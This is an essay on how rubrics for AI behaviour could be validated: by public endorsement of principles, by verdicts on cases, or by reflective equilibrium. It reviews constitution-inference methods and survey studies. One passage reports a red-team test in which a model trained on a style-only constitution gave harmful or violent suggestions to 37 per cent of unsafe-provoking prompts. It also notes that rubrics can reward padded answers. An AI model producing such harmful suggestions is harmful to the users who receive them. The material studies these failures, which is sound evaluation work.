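People often give different verdicts on two cases that differ only in irrelevant details, whereas a principle applied consistently gives the same result in both. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, argued partly for this reason that philosophers should stop treating verdicts on cases as data that a moral theory has to fit.

His main example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch, diverting it to a side track where it will kill one. Most people say he should throw the switch. In another version, the bystander is on a footbridge next to a very large stranger and could push the stranger off, so that his body stops the trolley. Most people say he should not do this, although the outcome is again one death instead of five.

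Philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies both answers. One proposal is that using a person merely as a means is wrong, which would condemn pushing the stranger but not throwing the switch. But suppose the side track loops back towards the five, and the large stranger is lying on the loop, where only hitting him will stop the trolley. Throwing the switch now uses him as a means, yet most people still approve.

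Singer thinks psychology explains the difference but nothing justifies it. Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they judged such cases, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the case involved direct personal violence. The minority who approved of such violence to reduce the number of deaths took longer to decide, and Singer infers that they had reasoned their way past an emotional reaction. For most of human evolution people could kill only at close range, so they have inherited strong feelings about pushing someone but none about flipping a switch. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally how long a method of killing has existed. He also cites Jonathan Haidt's finding that people may condemn an act, give up each of their reasons as the details of the story rule it out, and still condemn it.

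If Singer is right, a rubric that predicts verdicts accurately will reproduce distinctions like the one between pushing someone in front of a trolley and switching the trolley's track. A chatbot trained on it might learn to relax a rule for users who describe their troubles vividly and enforce it against users who state the same facts plainly. Verdicts are also noisy, which gives some people another reason to prefer simple principles.

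Singer acknowledged that the brain data were preliminary and called his paper no more than a sketch of an argument. He also accepted that facts about where a verdict comes from cannot show it is wrong without a moral premise. His premise is that physical closeness makes no moral difference, and someone who thinks direct violence is worse in itself will reject it.

The argument also gives little support to principles that are merely popular. Singer begins by praising the philosopher James Rachels for attacking the common belief that killing is worse than letting die, a distinction that Rachels found in a statement by the American Medical Association. That belief is a general principle that would probably do well in a public vote. Singer also says that duties to relatives and duties to return favours come from natural selection, and denies that this origin justifies them. He trusts only principles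 with a rational basis, such as Henry Sidgwick's axiom that one individual's good matters no more than another's. Even this axiom may have a cultural explanation. Singer distrusts common intuitions about abortion and suicide because centuries of Christianity shaped them, but Christianity also taught people to care about strangers.

Dale and Saad apply arguments of this kind to AI in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, and count them among the best empirical arguments for changing people's values. A developer who accepted these arguments would have to examine the public's principles as critically as its verdicts. Singer's argument therefore supports using reasoned principles as the standard, but a high endorsement rate does not show that a principle is reasoned.

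### Rare and serious situations

The argument from coverage is that principles can address situations that a sample of cases leaves out, and it does not depend on any theory of where moral judgments come from. Gabriel points out that people's choices give information only about situations they actually meet. Emergencies are rare, so choices reveal little about them, but how a system handles them may matter more than anything else it does. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves a threat to somebody's life. A random sample of 2,000 conversations then has an 82 per cent chance of containing no such conversation. If it contains none, the verdicts on it would give no reason to include a rubric item about saving lives. Members of the public can write that item without having seen a case.

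The obvious answer to this argument is to search for rare cases and collect verdicts on them, but a developer has to know what to search for, and a list of dangers is already close to a list of principles.

Bell and colleagues identify another way verdicts can miss important values. People can only compare the answers a model gives them. If the model is already polite and harmless, both answers in nearly every pair will be too, so nobody will choose between them based on those qualities. The preferences will then suggest that people care mostly about clarity and detail.

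Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, is meant to correct this by drawing on two sources. It takes contextual principles from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators compared pairs of answers and wrote down their reasons. A language model turns each reason into a general principle, software groups similar principles, and the model summarises the most typical members of each group. Another step tests how well each summary predicts the annotators' choices. The model picks the answer that fits the principle better, or marks the principle as irrelevant to that pair, and the principle's score is:

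score = choices predicted correctly ÷ (pairs to which the principle is relevant + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator penalises principles that are rarely relevant. If a safety principle is relevant to three pairs and predicts all three correctly, it scores 3 ÷ 12, or 25 per cent. If a principle about layout is relevant to 300 pairs and predicts 180 correctly, it scores 180 ÷ 309, or 58 per cent. The penalty stops a principle from scoring highly by luck on a few pairs, but it also lowers the scores of principles about rare and serious concerns.

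The general principles come from PRISM, a survey in which people described, before talking to any model, how an AI should behave whatever its task. A language model splits each description into separate principles. The grouping method protects minority concerns by giving each large enough cluster of similar views its own representation. Since there are no choices to predict, Bell and colleagues rank the groups by how closely their members' wording agrees, as a rough proxy for consensus. The final constitution has five principles from each source. Bell and colleagues stress that the rankings are not votes and that the people concerned would still have to discuss and ratify the result.

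To compare the two sources, they counted the records that contained at least one keyword for each of six themes:

| Theme | General statements of values (PRISM) | Reasons for choosing an answer (HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 10.7% | 2.5% |
| Fairness | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| Ethics | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| Tone | 25.5% | 3.6% |
| Factual accuracy | 33.1% | 25.1% |
| Directness | 8.3% | 14.2% |

Safety came up about four times as often in the general statements as in the reasons, and fairness about sixteen times as often. The argument from coverage predicts this gap. But one group of people described an ideal AI, while a different group explained why one answer to a particular prompt was better, so the figures cannot show how much of the gap comes from abstraction.

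Rarity does not seem to be the whole explanation, because politeness matters in almost every conversation, yet tone has the largest gap in percentage points. Perhaps people asked for general values name more values than people explaining a choice. A better test would ask the same participants for their principles and for their reasons in particular cases. Bell and colleagues recommend using a single population in future work.

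### Whole constitutions and single principles

Bell and colleagues then showed 51 people their constitution alongside one from Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that infers principles from preferences alone. Each had ten principles. The ones from Inverse Constitutional AI were almost entirely about clear, detailed and relevant answers. Bell and colleagues' constitution also included avoiding false or harmful information and acting without bias.

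| Number of participants choosing | Grounded list | Inferred list | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| For their own use | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| For governing AI in the United States | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| As having the better moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| As more acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| As more coherent | 25 | 9 | 16 |

Participants gave reasons for the first two choices. All 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded list. In half of the 20 responses that favoured the inferred list, participants expected it to produce more direct answers.

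The preference is clear, but its cause is less clear because the grounded method both adds general principles and uses annotators' written reasons, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. The participants also saw only lists of principles, not model answers, so their choices show which constitution they endorsed. Someone who thinks verdicts are the proper standard would want to know which model's answers they preferred.

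When fifty other people rated single principles from the two lists on a five-point scale, the advantage disappeared. Average personal agreement was 4.44 for the grounded principles and 4.57 for the inferred ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. Bell and colleagues also found no significant difference in suitability for governing AI or on six of seven other qualities. The exception was fairness, where the inferred principles scored higher. The highest-rated principle was to answer the user's specific request directly, while the one about acting impartially came eighteenth out of twenty.

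Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that people agree with almost any sensible principle, and only notice that safety is missing when they see the whole list. Under either explanation, the result is a problem for validating a rubric by averaging endorsement rates, because a rubric of ten popular items about style would pass even if it contained nothing about safety. If the purpose of validation is for people to authorise the rubric, they need to vote on the complete rubric as well as on its items.

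Such omissions can affect how a trained model behaves. Bell and colleagues trained two copies of a small open model, Mistral-7B, one on each constitution. The copies performed about equally on tests of knowledge and social bias. The researchers then gave both copies 100 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, and classified the responses themselves. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of the answers from the model with the grounded constitution and 37 per cent of those from the other. The first model also redirected the user or tried to reduce harm in 75 per cent of its answers, against 37 per cent for the second. These differences appeared even though the training instructions for both models included a general instruction to refuse unsafe requests.

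A gap of 26 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but the classification was loose. For example, the researchers marked a mock news article about a rumour that Samsung was planning a waterproof phone as a harmful suggestion, although the article called the rumour false. The researchers did not show the toxic prompts to survey participants, for ethical reasons, so here too nobody collected the public's verdicts. The experiment supports the claim that principles can make a model safer in situations that ordinary preference data neglect, but it does not show that the public would approve of the safer model's answers.

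### Whether broad principles settle anything

Critics of this view suspect that people agree on broad principles because those principles leave the difficult questions open. Moats and Ganguly give the example "The wisdom of elders is important". American Republicans and Democrats might both accept this, but it is hard to see what a chatbot should do differently because of it.

Parts of the public constitution that Huang and colleagues produced have the same weakness. Its principles include choosing the answer with the most good qualities and choosing the most acceptable answer. A grader can apply these only by already knowing which answer is better. The selection method also filtered out statements that would have settled conflicts. Participants voted on one statement that put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and another that put individual liberty above collective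 welfare, but neither had enough support across both groups. The final list includes principles favouring the common good and human autonomy without ranking them, and Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs to the model. Even the request for a scary story brings two of the public's principles into conflict, because another principle favours going along with the conversation "without filter".

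Defenders reply that drafters can make principles more specific and rank them. Gabriel cites John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people may act as they wish unless they harm others, and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which rank the ban on harming humans above the duty to obey them. Huang and colleagues suggest asking the public for principles at several levels of detail.

Ranking principles is different from weighting them. Suppose a rubric awards 5 points for not endangering anyone and 1 point for each of eight style items. A dangerous answer that meets every style item scores 8, and a safe answer that meets none scores 5. If safety ranks first, the grader compares style only between equally safe answers, so the safe answer wins no matter how many style items the drafters add.

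Making principles more specific can reduce agreement, as the exception for risk to life did in the invented example. A defender can accept this, because 61 votes for an exception that everyone has read may carry more authority than 88 votes for a rule to which many people silently added their own exceptions. If people endorse both versions, the developer should ask them which one takes priority instead of comparing the endorsement rates.

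That question is hard to answer without imagining a case, such as the man with chest pains. Huang and colleagues themselves recommend showing participants examples of a model's behaviour, and they see promise in asking people to judge particular cases. Defenders of principles can accept this if people use the cases to clarify what they mean and then vote on the revised wording, which remains the standard. But they then have to explain why a verdict on a case can justify rewriting a principle but can't count as evidence against a principle that nobody has revised.

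## The view that verdicts on cases should be the standard

On this view, a good rubric scores answers the way people judge them, and a verdict counts as evidence whether or not anyone later revises a principle. If a principle leads a model to give answers that people reject, the principle is wrong or badly worded, however popular it is. The view also fits how people encounter an AI system, because they read its answers and few ever look at its constitution.

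### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

People who can't settle their disagreements about principles can often agree about a case. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin argued this from experience in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In the 1970s, Jonsen was a member of a national commission that recommended rules for research on human subjects in the United States, and Toulmin was a consultant to it. The commissioners had different religions and professions. They usually agreed on whether a kind of research was acceptable, but disagreed when they explained why. Jonsen and Toulmin argue that the commissioners' agreement on cases did not depend on agreement about principles. The commission's history doesn't show that agreement on principles is impossible, since it also published three general principles in the Belmont Report.

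Casuistry is an old name for reasoning from the circumstances of particular cases instead of applying a general theory. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces the word to theologians and lawyers of the fourteenth to seventeenth centuries, and notes that some modern scholars rejected the practice because it lent itself to manipulation.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar argument about courts, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) applies to AI. Judges with incompatible theories of justice can agree on who should win a case and on a narrow reason for it, without going further. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, and thinks a society with many moral outlooks could hardly function without such agreements. Suppose three people read about the man with chest pains, and all want the chatbot to tell him to call an ambulance. One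 thinks a life matters more than a wish, another thinks a man in pain is not choosing freely, and the third believes God forbids him to neglect his body. All three can support a rubric item that recommends an ambulance in such cases. If the item included any one of their reasons, the other two might object.

Prothro and Grigg's survey is awkward for this argument, because the voters surveyed agreed far more on general principles than on how to apply them. A defender of verdicts can fairly reply that the voters had agreed only on words, and that the applications revealed an existing disagreement. But a defender who says this gives up the claim that cases generally produce more agreement than principles. The defender can still claim that people who agree on a case have agreed on what somebody should actually do.

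### How cases give a principle its meaning

A stronger argument is that nobody knows what a principle requires until people have applied it. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, takes this from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, a military truck the town wants to mount as a memorial, or an ambulance coming for a heart attack patient. The town could add definitions and exceptions, but those would contain words that need interpreting too. Hart argued that a word has a core of settled meaning and a fringe where judges have to use discretion. Each decision at the fringe becomes a precedent, and as precedents accumulate, people can predict how the next judge will read the rule.

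Hart thought that law was mainly rules and that cases filled them in. Sunstein instead thinks that law consists mostly of decided cases and comparisons between them, and that convictions about particular cases should have priority over general principles.

If Hart is right, two people who vote for "respect the user's autonomy" may have voted for different rules, and their endorsements alone wouldn't show it. But whether an answer respects autonomy is a different question from whether it is the right answer. A person may say that the ambulance reply overrides the man's autonomy and that the chatbot should give it anyway. Judgments about what a principle covers determine its meaning, but not whether the principle or the verdict should win when the two conflict. Sunstein's claim that verdicts have priority therefore needs a defence beyond Hart's argument.

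Caputo's proposal combines principles with cases. Participants in a public consultation would choose principles, a language model would generate examples of how each principle applies, and the participants would mark the examples that match what they meant. Researchers would then look for incompletely theorized agreements, where people with different principles decided a case in the same way. Caputo had not tested the idea when he proposed it. He expected difficulty because language models tend to produce typical examples, while participants most need to see the disputed cases at the edge of a principle.

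### Building a repository of cases

Feng and colleagues, the University of Washington team that took case law as its model, describe how to build a collection of decided cases for an AI system to consult. They tested the method on legal advice, starting with 33 questions that someone might ask a chatbot, many from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company says he has millions of users, sells their data and runs advertisements, and asks what his legal strategy should be.

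Next, 20 legal experts discussed in six small workshops which kind of reply would be appropriate. The options were a warning that the question violates the content policy, a refusal with advice to see a professional, a general answer, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. The researchers recorded which facts affected the experts' choices. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether children play, and what kind of data it collects. A language model then wrote new versions of each question, each changing one of these facts. Finally, members of the public were to rate each reply on a five-point scale for appropriateness, possible harm to themselves, and possible harm to others who ask the same question. They could also correct cases that made no sense.

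Varying the facts of a case matters because a single verdict does not show which facts it depends on. If people accept a specific answer when all the players are adults and reject it when some are children, their verdicts depend on age. But if facts interact, the number of cases grows quickly. Five facts with two possible values each give 32 combinations, and ten give 1,024.

Caputo objects that the experts decide which facts vary between cases, so the public can express a view only on distinctions that lawyers have already thought important. He would base the variations on principles the public had chosen. When he wrote, nobody had trained a language model on such a repository, so its effect on a model's behaviour was unknown.

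### Working back from verdicts to principles

A developer who has thousands of verdicts but no principles can try to infer principles from them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a compression problem. Its five-step method searches for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original verdicts as possible.

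1. A language model looks at one pair of answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair.
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The software picks one principle at random from each group and discards the rest.
4. For each pair, the model states which answer each remaining principle favours, or that the principle is irrelevant. The researchers compare these votes with the person's choice.
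5. They drop principles that hinder the reconstruction or that are relevant to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs, rank the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keep the top few.

To test the finished list, they gave it to a model and had the model judge pairs it had not seen. In one experiment they reversed all the human choices in a set of comparisons, so that the rejected answer counted as preferred. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed choices. With a constitution inferred from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66 per cent. On the original choices, the constitution made almost no difference, because GPT-4o's judgements already matched most of the annotators' choices.

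The reversal shows that the method can recover preferences the model does not share. It also means that a constitution inferred from bad verdicts will be bad. Hardly anyone would vote for the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy", but Findeis and colleagues found that it matched about 57 per cent of the relevant choices in one large dataset and 58 per cent in another. A principle favouring numbered lists matched over 70 per cent in two datasets, although it applied to fewer than a fifth of the pairs.

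If a developer infers a principle from people's verdicts and then removes it because nobody would endorse it, the developer is no longer using verdicts as the standard. A consistent defender of verdicts would instead collect better ones, for example by showing people a padded answer next to a shorter one with the same content. If people prefer the shorter answer, the developer can use those new verdicts to correct the earlier inference without appealing to a principle.

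The fifth step also discards principles that are rarely relevant. If only 10 pairs in 1,000 involve an emergency, the method drops a principle about saving lives even when it predicts all 10 choices. Bell and colleagues' formula only lowers such a principle's score.

Newer methods apply a similar test to whole rubrics. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues showed a language model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and had it write a rubric that explains the difference. The same model then judged the pair using the rubric, and they kept the rubric only if the model picked the preferred answer. A judging model with 8 billion parameters, trained on these rubrics, averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 61.7 for the best earlier model of similar size. But the model already knew which answer was preferred when it wrote each rubric, so passing the test shows only that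 the rubric fits that verdict. For the science and medical questions, Liu and colleagues used other models' scores, rather than human verdicts, to decide which answer was better.

### CoVal

CoVal, which Hitzig and colleagues released in January 2026, records both people's verdicts and their criteria. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, taken from the study that led OpenAI to amend its Model Spec. For each prompt, they first ranked four answers that a language model had written to represent different viewpoints. They saw six criteria for a good answer only after ranking, and rated each one from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, but nobody else saw those, so each has only one rating.

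With this order, the criteria could not influence the verdicts, because participants had already ranked the answers. However, someone who has just put an answer first may look for reasons to justify that choice and find some among the six ready-made criteria, so the order does not keep the verdicts from biasing the criteria.

Hitzig and colleagues removed criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or impossible to apply, which left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. They published two versions. The full version keeps all of these criteria, even those that contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the positively rated criteria include both avoiding moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it and providing relevant Islamic context. The core version merges duplicates and keeps, for each prompt, up to four highly rated criteria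 that are meant to be compatible.

The core score is simply the share of criteria that an answer meets. In the full version, each criterion that the answer meets contributes

contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

and the total is then divided by the highest score an answer could achieve. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but not much more. A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average contributes 6 × 2 = 12 points. A criterion that one person wrote and rated at 9 contributes 9. One participant's strong opinion can therefore count for three quarters as much as the moderate opinion of 16.

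The follow-up study tested these scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts. Of its 982 participants, 685 had taken part in the original study and returned to prompts they had already rated, and 297 were new. For each prompt, they ranked three answers: the one the crowd had originally liked best, a version of it a language model had rewritten to meet up to three of the criteria, and a version the model had rewritten the same number of times to be generally clearer and more helpful.

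| | Full rubric | Core rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choices between new answers | a little over 60% | a little over 60% |
| Crowd's ordering of the three new answers | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Crowd's ordering of the four original answers | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The first row is pairwise accuracy, which was much the same for new and returning participants. The other rows give the share of pairs that the rubric puts in the same order as the crowd's average ranking. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, or 0.5, in every row. The scores predicted people's choices better when the gap between two answers was wider, and were close to chance when the two scored nearly the same.

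An accuracy just over 60 per cent sounds poor next to 0.75, but the two figures are compatible if people disagree with one another. Suppose that on each pair a share m of people prefer the crowd's favourite, and that the rubric picks the favourite three times in four. Its accuracy on individual choices is then

0.75 × m + 0.25 × (1 − m) = 0.25 + 0.5m

An accuracy of 61 per cent gives m = 0.72. No rubric could then match more than about 72 per cent of individual choices. (If the rubric does better on pairs with larger majorities, the ceiling is lower still.)

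### What CoVal's figures measure

These results are good evidence that people's stated criteria for an answer to one prompt help predict which new answers to that prompt they and others will prefer. But every rubric in CoVal belongs to a single prompt, and the follow-up study reused prompts that already had rubrics, so it tested the rubrics on new answers and new people but not on new situations. Developers need more than this, because users ask chatbots questions that nobody has written criteria for. For example, a rubric for a question about polygyny in Senegal doesn't help to judge an answer about chest pains.

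The rewritten answers also make 0.75 hard to interpret. In each set of three answers, a model had rewritten one to meet the criteria, so that one would usually score higher. The test was still fair in an important respect, because participants could have disliked the rewritten answer, and the general rewrite partly controls for the benefit of extra polishing. But the figure depends on how people react to answers tailored to the rubric. A developer would also want to know how well the rubric ranks answers that a model produces in ordinary use, and accuracy on the pairs without the tailored answer would be a better guide to that.

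Agreement on the original answers, which involved no tailoring, was only 0.61 and 0.58. These figures probably overstate how well the rubrics perform, because participants wrote the criteria after reading those same answers. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the two studies directly, since the original answers had a wider range of scores. It may matter more that the original answers represented opposing viewpoints, whereas the new ones were three versions of the same popular answer. CoVal's rubrics may be better at recognising an improvement to an answer than at predicting which side people will take in a dispute about values.

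Even the core version can include criteria that people with different values would dispute. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The core criteria include keeping a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions, and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would not regard that affirmation as neutral. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. They don't treat a high score as the final standard, because the crowd's criteria may conflict with principles such as intellectual freedom or safety.

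### One verdict, many possible reasons

The nonsense message about a "flurk" showed how a developer can match a choice and miss the reason for it. Caputo retells a simpler example from Hart, in which a father takes off his hat as he enters a church to teach his son to do the same. The boy can't tell from this which features of the act to copy, and he might conclude that it matters which hand his father used, or what time of day it was. Findeis and colleagues accept that their method has the same problem. Several different constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, and possibly none of them is what the annotators had in mind.

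This matters because rules that fit the same old verdicts can give different answers in future cases. "Prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the answer with more information" favor the same answers until a model learns to pad. Training on the first rule would then reward the padding.

One reply is to collect more varied cases. If the boy also sees his father take his hat off with the other hand, and in the evening, he can rule out two of his theories. Feng and colleagues' variations work the same way. But such variations never eliminate every rival rule. As Sunstein admits, any two cases resemble each other in endless ways, so someone needs a view about which resemblances matter before choosing what to vary.

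Sunstein responds that general principles restrain people even less. He cites *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise a woman against her will. Justice Holmes offered an analogy, but Sunstein thinks he really reasoned from a sweeping principle of public welfare and never checked it against narrower principles that would have explained the earlier decisions just as well. A principle that broad can justify almost anything. The example supports testing principles against cases more strongly than it supports doing without principles, and in later work Sunstein conceded that reasoning by analogy needs some theory.

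Developers can also ask people for their reasons, as Hitzig and colleagues did. This narrows the possibilities with less work than collecting verdicts on thousands more cases, but the reasons are themselves statements that people endorse. A developer who uses them to choose between two rubrics that predict verdicts equally well therefore gives endorsement some authority, though only to break ties.

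### When a case leaves out the answer people want

The format of a case can also distort the verdict. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website that collected some 40 million decisions about what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. Visitors chose between two possible accidents. These differed in several ways at once, such as the number, age, sex and social status of the victims, and the researchers estimated statistically how much each difference affected people's choices. The results suggested that people want cars to spare the young over the old and, to a lesser degree, women over men.

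Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the format had produced some of these preferences, because visitors could not say that a car should ignore a person's sex or age. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how manufacturers should program such cars. One group had to choose which kind of person to save, and 87.7 per cent of them chose women over men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of both equally, and 97.9 per cent did so when the choice was between women and men.

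The two figures are consistent. A forced choice records which way people lean but not how strongly, so a large majority can result from a preference that hardly anyone would act on if they had an alternative. Abstract wording can't explain the difference, since both groups answered the same general questions and only the third option changed.

This danger is serious for rubrics. A developer who applied Inverse Constitutional AI to the first group's choices could infer the principle "save women rather than men". That principle would match almost 88 per cent of the choices, a far higher rate than CoVal's rubrics achieve, even though nearly everyone rejects it when given the option.

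Awad, Dsouza and colleagues defended their experiment in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, pointing out that Bigman and Gray's first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. An equally accurate third option would be to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It stayed high for sex, at 92.6 per cent, but 53.1 per cent now wanted cars to spare people obeying the law over people breaking it.

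Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After 13 decisions, visitors could adjust sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 people who did so, the most common position for sex and fitness was the midpoint, which fits the weak preferences in the original results. For age, people still favoured the young rather than equal treatment. Social status was the only factor for which the slider settings clearly differed from the decisions. People's decisions had favoured victims of high status, but on the sliders they wanted equal treatment.

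The sliders may also have influenced visitors' answers, because each started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on earlier choices. The two methods still give different results for age, since about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment in their first study. What people want may depend on how the question is asked, even when they can choose equal treatment.

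Defenders of verdicts can answer that the Moral Machine used badly designed cases, and that developers can design better ones. Developers could let participants call two answers equally good, reject both, or describe a better one. CoVal partly does this, because participants could rank answers as tied and add their own criteria. But its measure of pairwise accuracy leaves out ties. If Hitzig and colleagues' formula were applied to Bigman and Gray's second group, the 97.9 per cent who wanted equal treatment would be excluded, and the accuracy of a rubric that favours women would depend only on the remaining 2.1 per cent.

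## The view that principles and verdicts should be revised together

Under reflective equilibrium, someone who finds that a principle conflicts with a verdict may revise either one, and the two become a standard for a rubric only once they agree. Defenders of principles let people use cases to clarify the principles' wording, and defenders of verdicts can use people's stated reasons to break ties, but each side still lets one kind of judgment decide when the two conflict.

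### Goodman, Rawls and Daniels

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method for logic. People defend an inference by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and they defend the rules by showing that the rules permit the inferences people accept. Goodman thought this circularity was harmless. If a rule permits an inference that nobody can accept, logicians should change the rule, and if an inference breaks a rule they are unwilling to change, they should reject the inference.

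John Rawls applied the method to ethics in 1971 and gave it its name. He started from "considered judgments", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains as judgments people make when they know the relevant facts, are not frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain from the answer. These judgments can be about particular cases or very general matters, so someone's conviction that people should run their own lives goes into the process alongside her verdict on the man with chest pains.

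Rawls also discarded judgments that people make with hesitation. This is questionable, because a hesitant judgment may be the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who also judges, with little confidence, that equality matters. If he discards that judgment at the start, he loses something that might have changed his mind. It seems better to keep such judgments and record how hesitant people are about them.

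A person who finds principles to fit her initial judgments, with only small corrections to either, reaches a narrow reflective equilibrium. Rawls wanted a wide one, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology. He doubted that anyone could consider all of these. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, added that the background theories need some support of their own. Suppose a participant defends the ambulance reply by saying that a man in pain can't choose freely. Her theory adds support for the verdict if she knows of evidence that severe pain impairs decisions, but not if she believes it only because she wants the chatbot to send an ambulance.

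Agreement also requires that some of the beliefs support or explain others, as Daniels says in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Consistency isn't enough, because forty unrelated verdicts may be consistent and still give a developer no idea what to do about a forty-first case.

### Why neither first answer is the standard

Stated principles often leave out exceptions that people would accept, and verdicts on cases can depend on irrelevant details or a poor set of options. When a principle and a verdict conflict, at least one is mistaken, but the conflict alone doesn't show which. A developer who decides in advance to always follow principles, or to always follow verdicts, will correct some errors and build others into the rubric.

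The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the method as "a level playing field" for judgments of every kind, meaning that no class of them is treated as justified before the process begins. On this view, the invented Rubric A's 88 per cent endorsement and 55 per cent accuracy both measure it against people's first answers. It should be judged against the principles and verdicts that people still hold after they have seen where those answers conflict.

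Singer called the wide version of the method "close to vacuous" because it can accommodate any argument, including his own argument against trusting verdicts. Scanlon mostly agrees but doesn't consider this a serious objection, since a method for weighing arguments shouldn't determine in advance which ones are good. A more practical worry for validation is that a developer who may adjust the principles, the verdicts and the rubric until all three agree can make any rubric pass. The participants therefore have to finish revising before anyone scores the rubric, and the developer should test it on cases that weren't used in the revision.

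### A procedure for revising both

*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a university handout, reduces the narrow version to a recipe: start with moral judgments, filter them, propose principles that account for them, and revise one side or the other where they conflict. A consultation on a rubric could adapt it like this:

1. Participants judge a varied set of cases and say how confident they are in each verdict.
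2. They state principles that would explain the verdicts they are sure of, and add any others that appeal to them.
3. Independent readers work out which answer each principle favours in each case, and the organisers list the conflicts.
4. Participants see each conflict, with arguments on both sides, and change the principle, the verdict or neither.
5. They apply the revised principles to new cases, and go on until new cases no longer lead to changes.

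The fourth step requires a way to decide whether to revise the principle or the verdict. According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Reflective Equilibrium*, people should keep whatever seems most likely to be correct after reflection. They can give up a weakly held verdict if it conflicts with a principle that has good independent support, or revise a principle if it conflicts with a verdict they hold firmly.

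Suppose a participant endorses "respect the user's autonomy" but is certain that a chatbot should tell a man with chest pains to call an ambulance. She adds an exception for risk to life. Next, an experienced climber asks for a packing list for a dangerous solo ascent. Her new exception favours an answer that tries to talk him out of it, but she is sure the chatbot should just help, so she narrows the exception to people who may not realise they are in danger. Then a smoker who says he knows the risks asks which cigar to buy. She had mildly preferred the answer that urged him to quit, but her principle favours simply recommending a cigar. She can think of no reason for her verdict except that she dislikes smoking, so she changes the verdict. A rubric item based on her final principle would differ both from the principle she first endorsed and from what a developer would have inferred from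 her first verdicts.

Philosophers have seldom specified the steps much more exactly. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) note in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* that philosophers constantly invoke the method, but almost nobody had tried to state it formally. Two teams could follow the procedure above in good faith and still disagree about when a conflict is serious or when to stop.

### What a counterexample does to a principle

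The procedure assumes that ordinary people will revise their judgments when those judgments conflict. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested part of this assumption in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*. They used the principle that in matters of life and death one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives", which most people endorse quite strongly. Their counterexample was a case in which a surgeon could kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. Almost everyone thinks killing the patient would be wrong.

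In the study, 195 people recruited online each judged six short stories. For one group the last story was the transplant case, which the control group never saw. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle on a slider scored from 0 to 100, along with five unrelated statements that helped hide the study's purpose. Those who had just judged the transplant case agreed with the principle 0.79 standard deviations less than the control group. When 67 of the participants rated the principle again about six hours later, the gap was still 0.59 standard deviations, so a passing emotion is unlikely to have caused it.

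People might have stuck to their lower rating because they remembered giving it. So in a second experiment, which began with 373 people and had a final sample of 117, Horne and colleagues asked some participants about the principle only after the delay. They reported the probability that a randomly chosen member of the control group would rate the principle higher than a randomly chosen person who had judged the transplant case, which would be 50 per cent if the case had no effect. It was about 82 per cent immediately after the case. After the delay, it was 80 per cent among people who had already rated the principle and 67 per cent among those asked only then. Judging one case, with no discussion and no mention of a conflict, apparently weakened support for a popular principle for the rest of the day.

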